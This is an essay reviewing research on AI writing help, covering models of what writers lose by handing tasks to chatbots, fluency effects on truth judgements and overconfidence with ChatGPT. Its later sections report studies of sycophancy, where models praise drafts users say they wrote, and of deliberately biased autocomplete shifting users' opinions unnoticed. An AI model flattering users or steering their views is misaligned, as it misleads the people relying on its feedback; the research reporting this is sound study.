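One commenter on the earlier essay objected that AI prose, however good, doesn't guarantee that the person who posted it ever had the thoughts in it. Samoilov replied by distinguishing between reading to learn about an idea and reading to judge the author. The council is mostly reading about the bus to learn about the idea, so it may not matter who wrote the sentences. The defence is much weaker for a teacher marking an essay, who is reading to judge the author. Another commenter, who after long disappointment distrusted web pages that were obviously AI-written, made an exception for people translating their own work, since a translation's value depends almost entirely on the original.

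### Good examples, and learners who notice why

The arguments that AI help widens access can hold even if nobody's writing improves. To show that it also teaches, its defenders must first show that its examples are good, at least where the learner is weak. A chatbot would set a bad example if it replaced the resident's sentence about the 14 bus with one about "reliable public transport", and a beginner who mistakes fluency for quality might follow it anyway.

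They also need to show that learners notice why the new version is better and can apply that elsewhere. The pupil in the English class had just tried and failed to shorten the summary, which probably made the teacher's solution easier to appreciate. The reader pointed out that Claude usually explains its suggestions as well. But in the bus-stop case, Claude recommended its second option because it kept a conversational tone, and the reader eventually cut the sentence because the passage didn't need it. A beginner who trusted Claude's explanation would have learned something about tone but missed that the sentence could be cut.

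Both cases are one person's recollections, so they show that people can learn from examples, but not how often they do. A fairer test would give some beginners corrected drafts to study while others worked on their own drafts unaided for the same length of time. A week or two later, both groups would revise an unfamiliar text without help. If this view is right, the beginners who studied the corrections should find more of the faults and explain them better.

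## The view that it depends on which task is handed over

The third view is that whether AI help is good or bad for a writer depends on which task the writer hands over. Correcting the spelling in the resident's letter about the 14 bus is a different task from deciding what the resident should complain about. Fourie has developed this view most fully, using models from economics. Lan and Niu approach it from psychology and look at what learners do with help once they have it.

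Fourie's main example is an economic historian with an archive and two possible explanations, a well-known one and an unfamiliar one that accounts for a document the first can't explain. If she asks a chatbot for a draft before stating the problem herself, she will usually get a clear version of the well-known explanation. However much she edits it, she is comparing revisions of a finished text instead of building an account from the archive, and she may never be troubled by the document that doesn't fit. If she writes her own account first, the chatbot can improve the wording and the document stays in, though readers of the published paper couldn't tell which approach she had taken.

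### Seven tasks inside writing

Fourie divides writing into seven tasks and gives a starting view on handing over each one. The bus letter involves all of them:

| Task | In the bus letter | Fourie's starting view |
|:---|:---|:---|
| Putting settled content into words | Turning "14 bus, midnight, Fridays" into a sentence | Often fine to hand over |
| Making a vague idea explicit | Working out that the last bus leaves before the hospital shift ends | Builds the writer's ability when learning or discovering |
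| Producing alternatives | Trying one letter about safety and another about staffing | Useful only if the writer has some way to compare them |
| Revising and criticising | Noticing that the request comes too late | People and AI may work well together here |
| Selecting and verifying | Checking the timetable and dropping a doubtful claim | The author remains accountable |
| Designing the narrative | Opening with a nurse stranded after work | Part of judgement, because it changes what readers believe |
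| Practising deliberately | Writing letters in order to get better at them | Today's letter can't show what the practice is worth |

Most of Fourie's argument depends on the first two rows. He writes $d_L$ for the chatbot's share of the wording and $d_R$ for its share of first putting the problem into words, each from 0 to 1. A resident who types a rough but complete note about the hospital shift and asks for a tidy letter has a high $d_L$ and a $d_R$ close to 0. A resident who types "write to the council about the buses" has a high value for both. Someone who asks a chatbot what to argue and then writes every sentence themselves looks diligent, but they have still handed over the task that worries Fourie most.

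Students make both sorts of request. *Co-Writing with AI* (2026), a study of academic writing, found that when students used AI for planning, 54% asked for an outline to start drafting from and 46% had it order or reorganise their points. When they used it for reviewing, 75% asked for proofreading and 43% asked it to find unclear sections. Having AI reorder a student's existing points may leave $d_R$ low, but asking for an outline before the student has any points raises it.

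McCloskey's claim that nobody can separate working out ideas from writing them up threatens this whole scheme. Fourie accepts that authors find flaws by writing, so his model counts the author's later judgement as a product of writing. But he also treats drafting and judging as separate costs, and he admits that giving them separate symbols doesn't make them separate. He therefore limits that part of the model to tasks where the two hardly affect each other, such as describing a settled method. They affect each other most in an original argument from uncertain evidence, where he thinks handing over the work is most dangerous. In practice, he and McCloskey recommend nearly the same thing, which is that writers draft their own account, get criticism, and revise.

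### Five versions or twenty

The case for handing over the wording rests on how many versions of an argument a writer can afford to try. Fourie gives an author 40 hours to find the argument of a paper. If each serious reformulation takes seven hours to draft and one hour to check against the evidence, the number she can examine is

$$\frac{40}{7+1} = 5$$

If a chatbot cuts the drafting to one hour and checking still takes an hour, it becomes

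$$\frac{40}{1+1} = 20$$

She can now test four times as many arguments, but the chatbot has checked none of them. She spends 20 hours checking drafts, up from 5, which is half her time. Even if drafting took no time, she could check only 40 versions. An author who asks for a hundred versions and reads the first few hasn't tried a hundred arguments, and in the supplement to his paper Fourie counts only the versions that the author checks.

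Each extra version also helps less than the one before, because it is only useful if it beats the best so far. If a version's quality were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best of five would average 0.83 and the best of twenty 0.95. The real gain is probably smaller, since versions from one chatbot tend to resemble each other.

These figures assume that the author recognises the best version when she sees it, which a beginner may not.

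### Judgement as a stock

Economists use "stock" for a quantity that builds up and runs down over time, such as savings. Fourie treats a writer's judgement as a stock that grows with practice and shrinks with disuse:

$$J_{t+1} = (1-\delta)J_t + L(g, r, v, f; J_t)$$

- $J_t$ is the writer's judgement now, and $J_{t+1}$ is the same writer's judgement in the next period.
- $\delta$ (delta) is the share that fades each period. If it is 0.1, the writer keeps 90%.
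- $L$ is what the writer learns during the period.
- $g$ is generation, the work of turning a vague idea into explicit words.
- $r$ is active revision.
- $v$ is verification, which means checking claims against sources and data.
- $f$ is feedback from others. When a student emails a professor unaided, in Ren and Cho's account, the reply is feedback of this sort, and it gives the student a little more confidence.
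- The second $J_t$, after the semicolon, allows the same practice to teach a beginner and an expert different amounts.

A writer who lets a chatbot state the problem does less generation, but someone who has already worked out what to say might lose little by letting a chatbot phrase it. The effect on the other three activities depends on the tool. A chatbot that supplies a finished answer can replace all four, while one that criticises the writer's own attempt may lead to more revision and feedback. Bastani and colleagues found a similar contrast in school mathematics, where pupils who used an ordinary chatbot did worse once they lost it, while an AI tutor restricted to hints largely avoided this harm.

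Some invented numbers show how the differences add up. Suppose two writers start with 100 units of judgement and lose 10% each period. One does most of the work and gains 15 units a period through practice, and the other hands much of it over and gains 6:

| Period | Gains 15 a period | Gains 6 a period |
|:---|---:|---:|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 105 | 96 |
| 2 | 110 | 92 |
| 3 | 114 | 89 |
| 4 | 117 | 86 |
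| 5 | 120 | 84 |

Beginners wouldn't start at 100. With the same invented rates, a beginner who starts at 20 and does most of the work would reach about 73 after five periods, while one who hands much of it over would reach about 36. The second beginner would still have improved, and could reasonably feel that the chatbot had done no harm. A researcher would need to compare the two beginners to find the loss, because testing the second one before and after would show only progress.

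No one has measured these rates for writing. Fourie says the four activities are a modelling choice because existing studies don't separate their effects.

The loss also matters more to some people than to others. Fourie values a piece of writing as $Q_t + \omega J_{t+1}$, where $Q_t$ is the quality of today's text, $J_{t+1}$ is the writer's future judgement, and $\omega$ is the weight someone gives to that judgement. An editor deciding whether to publish one article can set $\omega$ near zero, and so could the resident who only wants a later bus, but a university teaching first-year students shouldn't.

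Fourie expects AI to narrow the gap between stronger and weaker writers' texts but widen the gap in what they can do alone. He thinks weaker writers will more often ask a chatbot to frame the problem, and they have more to learn from framing it themselves. He acknowledges that this prediction assumes a lot, and it could reverse if the tool gave its heaviest users more feedback and more reasons to revise.

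### Why the first draft is hard to leave behind

Writers who aren't sure how good an argument is can often still say whether it is better or worse than another one. Economists call the thing people compare against a *reference point*. Fourie suspects that a chatbot's first draft becomes one, and that writers then give extra credit to any version that resembles it:

$$\tilde{q}_i = q_i + \alpha\, s(x_i, x_0) + \varepsilon_i$$

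Here $\tilde{q}_i$ is how good version $i$ seems to the writer and $q_i$ is how good it actually is. The term $s(x_i, x_0)$ measures how closely version $x_i$ resembles the chatbot's first draft $x_0$. The weight $\alpha$ is how much that resemblance counts, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random error. Fourie takes from existing theory the idea that $\alpha$ grows when the writer is uncertain. He adds his own conjecture that it also grows when the writer's judgement is weak.

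Random error and a bias towards the first draft have different effects. If errors are random, a writer who checks more versions will still tend to end up with a better one, only more slowly. A biased writer can end up with a worse one. Fourie demonstrates this with an extreme case. Each new version has a one-in-five chance of repeating the familiar account, which has a true quality of 0.3. The other versions are original, and their quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The biased writer picks the familiar account whenever it appears. On average, the version each writer keeps has this quality:

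| Versions checked | Writer biased towards the familiar account | Writer who ranks correctly |
|:---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 0.94 |

Going from five versions to twenty harms the biased writer, because the familiar account is then almost certain to be among them. Few real writers would be so rigid, and a milder bias wouldn't necessarily make extra versions harmful. But the example shows that a writer can't always make up for poor judgement by asking for more drafts.

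A chatbot's first draft is also a *default*, an option that stands unless someone rejects it. Before chatbots, the default was a blank page, and writers who couldn't pay someone had to attempt a text themselves to get an acceptable one. A writer who asks a chatbot for a draft has a plausible text without doing anything more.

Stopping there is often sensible, since a good draft that took no effort leaves less to gain from another attempt. Fourie worries that writers will stop sooner than they would think wise on reflection, because people tend to give effort now more weight than benefits later. Suppose another attempt would take 4 units of effort and improve the text by 6. A patient writer would carry on. A writer who counts later benefits at 60% of their value would see a gain of 3.6, which is less than 4, and stop.

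Evidence from outside writing supports parts of this. Fourie cites a review of 58 studies in which defaults had a sizeable effect on people's choices, though they matter less to people who know what they want. Defaults should therefore sway the resident who already knows about the hospital shift less than the one who only feels that the buses are bad. He also cites an experiment in which engineers copied flaws from an example design even after the researchers had warned them about those flaws. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), a study of people who write spoken descriptions of videos, similarly warns that editors may accept or lightly alter AI drafts that they ought to rebuild.

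The order of work can also affect how writers feel about the result. In *Timing Matters* (2025), people who used a language model before thinking of their own ideas felt less ownership of the results and less confidence in their creativity than people who used it afterwards. They also produced slightly fewer ideas, though that difference could be due to chance. None of these studies tested whether writers prefer versions that resemble a chatbot's first draft, and neither did an experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which a biased writing assistant shifted people's opinions.

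### Which predictions have evidence

Fourie draws five predictions from his models and says how well the evidence supports each:

| Prediction | Evidence so far |
|:---|:---|
| Cheaper drafting improves arguments, most of all for people writing in a second language | Their output of papers seems to have risen most, but nobody has measured the quality of the arguments |
| Handing over formative work improves the text and weakens the writer | The mathematics experiment supports the contrast, but nobody has tested it in scholarly writing |
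| Writers drift towards a generated first draft and stop too soon | Untested on scholars |
| Fluent prose becomes a weaker sign of quality | Hiring and investment experiments support it |
| Shared starting points narrow the questions that a field asks | No direct test |

On the last prediction, Fourie cites an analysis of 41.3 million scientific papers in which work using AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than comparable work without it. Most of the AI work used older machine learning rather than chatbots, and scientists who use AI may simply choose fields with plenty of data.

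The predictions about learning and about first drafts matter most for inexperienced writers, but they have the least support from studies of writing. Fourie says he would conclude that the costs he describes are small if writers who start from a generated draft later write as well without the tool as those who drafted first, and end up no closer to the chatbot's framing.

Studies that compare different ways of using the same chatbot address the question more directly. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) let some undergraduates use ChatGPT while they learned about a technical topic and wrote an essay, while a comparison group worked without AI. A week later, all the students wrote another essay on the same topic without AI. A research assistant read the chat logs and sorted the ChatGPT users by how they had used it. Some had it do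 the work, and their first essays scored 1.5 standard deviations above the comparison group's, a very large difference. Their second essays scored slightly below the comparison group's. Others worked with ChatGPT, mainly asking it to explain things. Their essays scored 0.09 standard deviations above the comparison group's at first and 0.23 above a week later, although chance could explain either difference.

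We would expect this if the conditional view were right, but only 9% of the students who used ChatGPT, or about six people, had it do the work. They also chose to use it that way, so they may have cared less about the topic to begin with.

Experiments that assign people to a way of using AI avoid this problem. Contractor and Reyes found six that steered some learners towards working with AI instead of having it do the work. In four, those learners later scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on tests. In another, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but didn't raise their exam marks. In the last, students learned no more from a specially designed tutor than from ordinary ChatGPT. So how people use a chatbot often affects what they learn from it, though test scores are only indirect evidence about writing. Experience may matter too. In a study that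 Contractor and Reyes cite, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.

Some results from one small study run against Fourie's account. In *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-efficacy*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) had Korean undergraduates write two essays with ChatGPT's help on ideas, on sentences, on both or on neither. The students rated their confidence in their writing from 0 to 100. Between the two essays, confidence rose by 11 points among those who had help with ideas and fell by about 6 among those who had help with sentences. This is the opposite of what one would expect if wording were the safer task to hand over.

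The study had only 13 participants, two of whom had help with ideas alone, so it can't settle much. It also measured confidence, which can rise when skill does not. Song and colleagues suggest that the students who had help with sentences felt worse about their own prose after comparing it with the chatbot's. If so, their lower confidence may have been more accurate.

### Calibration, bypassing and uptake

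Two people can hand over the same task and learn different amounts. Lan and Niu try to explain why with a theory of what happens between a learner receiving a suggestion and later writing something new. The theory starts with *calibration*, how closely writers' estimates of their own work match those of competent judges. Lan and Niu widen the idea to include how well learners judge whether the chatbot's advice is good and whether they understand it well enough to use it.

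The two learners who got the same correction to "online classes make students convenient" were both right to trust the chatbot. One also noticed and filled a gap in their own understanding, which Lan and Niu call *strategic uptake*, and later used "convenient" correctly. The other accepted the correction and moved on, and may have assumed they more or less knew the rule already.

That learner bypassed the lesson by letting the chatbot do what they were meant to learn. *Bypassing* is narrower than *offloading*, which is using any outside aid to reduce mental work, whether or not that work would have taught anything. It also differs from relying on a chatbot too much, because a learner can bypass an operation even when every suggestion is correct.

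It isn't always easy to tell whether a learner has taken up the AI's advice or only used it to get a better version. In Lan and Niu's theory, a learner who accepts a complete rewrite has taken up the advice if they work out why it is better, and so has one who rejects a suggestion because it changes the meaning. Spending an hour prompting and comparing outputs doesn't count if the only aim is a better version, nor does asking for an explanation and then copying the answer without applying it.

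Lan and Niu therefore want researchers to name the operation in advance and look for bypassing while the person is writing, rather than infer it from a poor result on a later test. Otherwise the claim that bypassing harms learning would be true by definition, and no experiment could count against it.

In Fourie's table, putting settled content into words is often fine to hand over, but this also depends on what the writer is trying to learn. Finding the words is mostly an obstacle for a researcher with good data who writes English slowly, but it may be the lesson for someone on an English course, even though both might paste in the same sentence and ask for a correction. Someone trying to develop editorial judgement needs to diagnose the fault themselves.

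Learners may also be worst at noticing bypassing when the AI changes their argument, where it matters most. Lan and Niu point out that a learner can check a grammar correction against a familiar rule but may not yet have the knowledge to judge a change to an argument.

Lan and Niu's prediction falls between the first two views. A chatbot might point to a problem, give part of a solution, or replace the whole passage. They expect the partial solution to teach most, because a bare hint can leave learners stuck and a full replacement leaves them nothing to do. They also expect unrestricted AI use before a first attempt to widen the gap between a learner's assisted draft and what that learner can write later with less help. Nobody has yet tested the theory as a whole, and much of the research behind it studied university students, many of them learning English in Asia.

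### The questions that divide the three views

The three views agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Sparrow and Flenady accept that chatbots can suggest improvements, and Stafiniak accepts that a chatbot can build a persuasive case for a bad idea. They disagree mainly about five questions:

1. *Does fluent text mislead the person who asked for it?* Mills's argument needs writers to mistake a smooth page for a finished thought. If most of them can tell that the letter about the "vital role" of public transport is empty, they have lost much less of a warning.
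2. *Does polishing a text preserve its meaning?* Fourie can treat wording as a fairly safe task only if the claims survive the edit. If they often change, McCloskey's objection applies to ordinary copy-editing as well as to original arguments.
3. *Can people learn taste by choosing between drafts?* Samoilov thinks they have to produce sentences themselves. If choosing also works, a writer who compares twenty versions is getting practice as well as a better text.
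4. *What can writers do once the tool is gone?* Supporters of drafting for oneself expect weaker unaided work, and those who think AI teaches by example expect stronger work. On the conditional view, the result should depend on what the writer handed over and what they did with the answer.
5. *Does training, or a better order of work, help?* Fourie recommends writing your own account before asking for finished prose, but he concedes that true beginners may need an example first. He also reports an experiment on persuasive explanations in which reasoning privately beforehand gave people little protection. Even if the conditional view is right, it won't help beginners much unless they can learn to hold back the right task when a finished draft is one request away.

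## Does fluent text mislead the person who asked for it?

Suppose a chatbot has written the letter about the "vital role" of public transport, and the resident thinks it makes a strong case. Smooth wording may have made the letter's claims seem truer, or made the resident feel they understand the problem better than they do. The resident may have mistaken the chatbot's skill or opinions for their own. Or a chatbot may have told them that the letter was good.

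Researchers have run experiments on all three possibilities, mostly with quizzes, logic problems and opinion surveys rather than drafts. People often misjudge work they have done with AI. But people working without AI misjudge their work badly too, so it is much less clear that AI makes the problem worse.

### Why easy reading can feel like truth

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) asked 229 students to judge whether 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", were true. Half the statements were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. They appeared on a white screen, some in colours that stood out, such as dark blue and red, and others in fainter colours, such as yellow and light blue. The students judged the faint statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clear ones more often. Since the colour had no bearing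 on whether a statement was true, the students seem to have treated ease of reading as a sign of truth.

The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. Having encountered a statement before has a larger effect. Dechêne and colleagues combined 70 studies of repetition and found an effect of 0.49.

In 2013 Shana Carpenter and colleagues found something similar with lectures. Students watched a short video of a lecturer explaining a scientific topic. In one version the lecturer spoke smoothly and looked at the camera, and in the other the same lecturer read haltingly from notes. Students who saw the smooth version expected to remember more, but the two groups remembered about the same amount, so the smooth delivery only made students' predictions less accurate.

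Psychologists disagree about whether ease itself produces this kind of confidence. In *Perceptual Fluency Affects Judgments of Learning Non-analytically and Analytically*, Susser and colleagues showed people a matching or mismatching prompt before each word. People always named the word faster after a matching prompt, but they expected to remember it better only when the prompt was obvious. They may have relied on a belief that easy things are memorable, rather than on a feeling of ease. If so, changing the belief might change the judgement.

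Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil's 2002 experiments are the most relevant to writing. The researchers asked people to rate how well they understood the way everyday things work, such as zips and flush toilets. The ratings fell after people wrote a step-by-step explanation, because trying to explain the device had shown them what they didn't know. Ratings fell much less when the questions were about facts, such as the capitals of countries. Rozenblit and Keil called the original overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

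This is good evidence for Mills's claim that writing shows you when an idea isn't ready. Someone who has a chatbot write the explanation skips the step that lowered the ratings. But Rozenblit and Keil's participants were overconfident before they had written or read anything. A resident who feels sure they know what is wrong with the buses may have felt equally sure before opening the chatbot. In that case the chatbot has left a false sense of substance in place rather than created one.

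### Reading a text you asked for

Students judging a statement about where an obscure city is have little to go on except how easy the sentence is to read. But the resident knows when the hospital shift ends, and won't believe that it ends at nine just because the sentence is well written. Ease of reading should influence the resident more when they can't check a claim, such as one about how poor bus services affect loneliness. The chatbot is also most likely to have added claims of this kind.

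*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes an experiment on chatbots' explanations that is closer to the resident's situation than one on coloured text. Steyvers and colleagues found, with 301 participants, that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling the right answers from the wrong ones. Koch suspects that readers also become more confident in their own understanding, because following a clear explanation feels much like understanding the subject, but the experiment doesn't establish that. Koch also cites work by von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations improved people's judgement by helping them see where their reasoning differed from the model's.

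Fluent text may seem even more convincing to someone who has been struggling with a draft. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* tests the theory that a statement seems especially true when it is unexpectedly easy to read after several difficult ones. A writer who pastes in an hour's worth of clumsy notes and gets back a clean page goes through the same change from difficult to easy reading. Nobody seems to have tested whether this affects how writers judge the page.

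People can also learn not to treat ease as a sign of truth. *Reversing the Truth Effect* used three experiments to test the idea that people link ease with truth because the two usually go together in their experience. When training reversed this relationship, people began to judge easy statements as less true. The effect carried over from statements that were easy to see to ones that were easy because they were familiar.

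Mills, who now stops reading when he suspects AI prose, may have learned the same lesson from experience. The lesson is harder to learn for the person who asked for the text, because they need to find out when fluent text was wrong or empty. If the council never replies, the resident won't know whether the letter was the reason.

Fourie also points out that visible mistakes make readers slow down, and a fluent draft has few of them. Its main error may be an assumption that isn't marked as uncertain. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) finds a similar pattern across several studies of AI. Instant, fluent answers remove the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to check, and this seems to affect novices most. But these studies mostly looked at AI use as a whole, so speed and convenience could explain the lack of checking just as well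 as fluency does.

### Whose skill do people overrate?

People who credit the tool can overrate the finished work without overrating their own skill. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) collected the data needed to distinguish these two errors, although their participants solved logic problems rather than writing.

In the first of two experiments, 246 people in the United States answered 20 questions from the Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT beside the questions on the screen. They had to send it at least one message about each question. Before and after the test, they guessed how many questions they would get right with ChatGPT, how many they would get right without it, and how many it would get right on its own:

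| | Average guess before | Average guess after | Average score |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| Person with ChatGPT | 16.0 | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| Person without ChatGPT | 11.6 | 11.6 | 9.5 |
| ChatGPT alone | 16.5 | 17.7 | 13.7 |

The score of 9.5 comes from 3,543 people who had answered the same questions without AI in an earlier study.

People overestimated their score with ChatGPT by about three and a half points. Their opinion of ChatGPT, which was already too high, rose further, but their estimate of their own unaided ability didn't rise. So they seem to have overestimated the joint score mainly because they overrated the tool, not because they mistook its ability for their own.

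Some people seem to have shared more of the credit with ChatGPT. Thirty-one participants described it as a partner, using phrases such as "we did this". On average, they thought they had got 18.2 questions right but had actually got 13.1.

The second experiment had its own comparison group and promised people a small bonus for guessing their score accurately. The 245 people with ChatGPT scored 13.3 and guessed 17.1. The 207 people without it scored 9.7 and guessed 13.6. ChatGPT improved people's scores a lot, but both groups overestimated their scores by just under four points.

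AI may have changed who overestimates, however. Without AI, people who do badly on a test tend to overrate their score while people who do well tend to underrate it, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues modelled the share of questions a person thinks they got right as

$$\text{guess} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta + b}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ (theta) is how well the person can do the task, $b$ is a general tendency to guess too high, and $\sigma$ (sigma) is how poorly the person can sense their own level. The function $\Phi$ turns the result into a share between 0 and 1. A large $\sigma$ pulls everyone's guess towards the middle. In the earlier study without AI, $b$ was 0.23 and $\sigma$ was 1.78. With ChatGPT they were 0.45 and 1.01. For two people at different levels, those values give these guesses:

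| Actual share correct | Guess without AI | Guess with AI |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 31% | 44% | 48% |
| 84% | 76% | 92% |

The stronger person is too modest without AI, but both the stronger and the weaker person are too confident with it. If this carried over to writing, skilled writers would lose the modesty that makes them recheck their drafts. But this comparison is between two separate studies that worded the question differently. In the second experiment, too, the lowest scorers with ChatGPT still overestimated themselves by more than the highest scorers did. Luck would explain part of that gap, since the lowest scorers include people who had a bad day.

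Koch treats these experiments as the central evidence for a broader theory. It holds that people judge their ability by what they produce, so when AI improves the product, they think they are more able, even though their understanding hasn't kept up. The unchanged guess of 11.6 counts against that. An experiment by Li and colleagues supports the theory better. In it, people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence that an AI system expressed, and stayed high after the AI was gone. Koch says researchers still need to test the theory on writing.

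Larger tests have found no illusion of mastery either. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) compared 704 people in five groups, one without AI, and asked them to predict their score on a final test marked out of six. Every group did better than it predicted. People without AI underestimated their score by 0.93 points and people with ordinary AI help by 0.53. That small difference is consistent with AI making people more confident, but chance could easily explain it. Lira and colleagues' experiments with cover letters, a task much closer to the resident's, also found none.

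These null results make it unlikely that AI help routinely gives people a greatly inflated view of their own ability. They can't rule out a small effect, or one that builds up over months of use. They also concern a different error from the one Mills describes, since the resident may know they couldn't have written the letter and still mistakenly think it makes a substantive point.

### Not noticing what the tool contributed

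People may also fail to notice how much a chatbot has influenced their answers. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, gave 342 Chinese undergraduates 24 questions on logic, data and the reliability of claims. One group worked alone. A second group gave a first answer, consulted ChatGPT, then gave a final answer. A third group did the same but also answered three questions about their reasoning before finishing. ChatGPT was right about two-thirds of the time.

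Students who simply consulted ChatGPT accepted 62% of its wrong answers. Their confidence rose 8.9 points out of 100 between the first answer and the last, compared with 1.5 points for students working alone. They also tended to credit their own ability and effort when they were right, and to blame ChatGPT or the question's difficulty when they were wrong. This tendency averaged 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, and was half as large among students who had to explain their reasoning.

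Much of the extra confidence was justified. Students with ChatGPT ended up 7.7 points more confident than students working alone, but they also got 6.6 percentage points more of the answers right. On average, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by only slightly more than the other students' did. They were still too confident about particular wrong answers, a separate problem that may not show up in an average.

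Ren also concludes that students underestimated how much they had relied on ChatGPT, but the published figures are inconsistent. ChatGPT was right on 66% of the questions, and students accepted 62% of its wrong answers. To get 72% of all the questions right, they must have given the same answer as ChatGPT at least 80% of the time, but Ren reports 59%. It isn't clear which figure is wrong, and the claim about underestimating depends on the 59%. Even with correct figures, the measure couldn't show that students underestimated their reliance in general. It compares each student's position on two standardised scales, which can show that one group underestimated more than another.

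A much larger study, in which participants were writing, provides stronger evidence that people miss an AI's influence. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in March 2026 by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, reports two experiments with 2,582 people. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal and whether felons should be allowed to vote. The researchers gave some of them an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and was set up to favour one side.

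In a survey after the task, people who had used the assistant gave opinions closer to the AI's. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that the shift was about half a point on a five-point scale and occurred even in people who didn't accept the suggested text. Most people found the suggestions reasonable and didn't notice the bias or the change in their own views. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no real difference.

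The suggestions also changed people's opinions more than reading the same kind of argument did. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the researchers attribute this to people in effect writing the biased views themselves when they used the assistant, since writing something can change what you believe. This complicates the advice to stay involved in the drafting. A resident who writes a letter sentence by sentence with an AI's suggestions may absorb more of its opinions than one who reads a finished draft.

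Williams-Ceci and colleagues built in the bias deliberately, whereas an ordinary chatbot asked for help with a bus letter has no position to promote. But if its suggestions keep returning to isolation and the local economy, the resident may finish the letter believing that these were their original complaint. That would be the kind of false sense of substance Mills worries about, because the resident would hold the opinion sincerely and could even defend it. However, the experiments measured opinions on well-known controversies and didn't test whether people could give reasons for their new views.

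### When the chatbot praises the draft

Language models tend to agree with their users and flatter them, which researchers call *sycophancy*. A writer who asks whether a draft is any good may therefore get a kinder answer than the draft deserves. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini. They told the "objective" version to put accuracy first and point out bad reasoning, another to flatter users mildly, and a third to flatter them strongly. They gave the baseline version no instructions about accuracy or flattery.

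Even the baseline model assessed work more positively when users said they had written it or liked it. Naveed and Fain had it assess arguments, poems and mathematical work with and without a note from the user. When one assessment was more positive than the other, it was the one with the note 80% of the time for "I wrote" and 95% of the time for "I really like". Without bias, both figures would be about 50%. They were about 65% for the version told to be objective, so that instruction reduced the flattery but didn't end it.

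Naveed and Fain had 200 participants discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of the versions. People rated the objective version 3.7 out of 5 for respect and the strongly flattering one 4.5. They were also less satisfied with the objective version than with any of the others, and trusted it less than the baseline. The flattering versions did no better than the baseline, perhaps because the baseline was already so agreeable. People who talked to the objective version lost confidence in their opinion in 14% of discussions, compared with 4% for the baseline.

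A separate group of 198 people took part in the writing experiment. Each wrote two emails alone, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They then got at least two rounds of feedback from one version of the model and revised the emails themselves. Another OpenAI model scored the drafts from 0 to 5 without knowing which were first drafts or who had given the feedback:

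| Feedback from | Average words added | Average gain in score |
|:---|---:|---:|
| Objective version | 14.7 | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 8.9 | 0.29 |
| Mildly flattering version | 6.7 | 0.32 |
| Strongly flattering version | 8.8 | 0.24 |

People who got objective feedback added more words than those who got mild flattery, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the final emails were almost equal in quality once Naveed and Fain adjusted for the first drafts.

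Naveed and Fain's study does not show that flattery is harmless to writers. The emails were simple, and 64% of the participants rated their written English as advanced, so many had little room to improve. The researchers also gave all four versions of the chatbot a list of what each email had to do, and told them they could say whether the draft did it. With that list, even a flattering version might mention a missing request, but a resident who just asks "Is this good?" gives the chatbot no such list.

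Naveed and Fain didn't ask the writers how good they thought their emails were. Two people can write equally good emails even if one knows far better what is still wrong with theirs, so the experiment can't show whether praise makes writers think their work has more substance than it does. Other studies that Naveed and Fain cite suggest that it could. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering AI made people more confident that they were right in personal conflicts, and Rathje and colleagues found that it made people more certain of their political views.

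People's preferences may make the problem worse over time. Fourie cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people who had to think through an AI's recommendations relied on them less when they were wrong, but disliked the versions that required this. Writers who choose the assistant they most enjoy may end up with the one that criticises them least.

### Are novices more exposed?

It depends on what the person is new to. Someone can be a novice at writing, at the subject of the text, or at using AI, and researchers have rarely studied these separately.

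Knowing the subject probably gives the most protection, as it did for Grunewald with the paragraph about chip smuggling. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which a flattering chatbot made it harder for novices to correct their misunderstandings during a technical task. The research on ease and truth also predicts the most trouble for novices, since people who know little about a claim have little to judge it by except how easily it reads.

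Experience with AI doesn't protect people as clearly. In Fernandes and colleagues' first experiment, people who said they understood AI well were slightly worse at judging their own scores. Ren found that students who rated themselves better at evaluating AI output accepted fewer wrong answers, but more frequent users accepted more. All these correlations are weak and rely on people's descriptions of themselves.

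In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing assistants to write a cover letter with one. Some watched a video about how to use the assistant, and others watched a longer one that also explained how it produced its suggestions. The researchers deliberately put spelling and grammar mistakes into some of the suggestions. In interviews, all the participants said they noticed mistakes, but those who had seen the longer video found the assistant easier to use and left more grammatical errors in their letters. Rismani and colleagues suspect that understanding the tool made people trust it too much. The sample was small and a short pilot had pointed the other way, so the finding is far from settled, but it suggests that a lesson on how language models work won't be enough to make beginners check the output.

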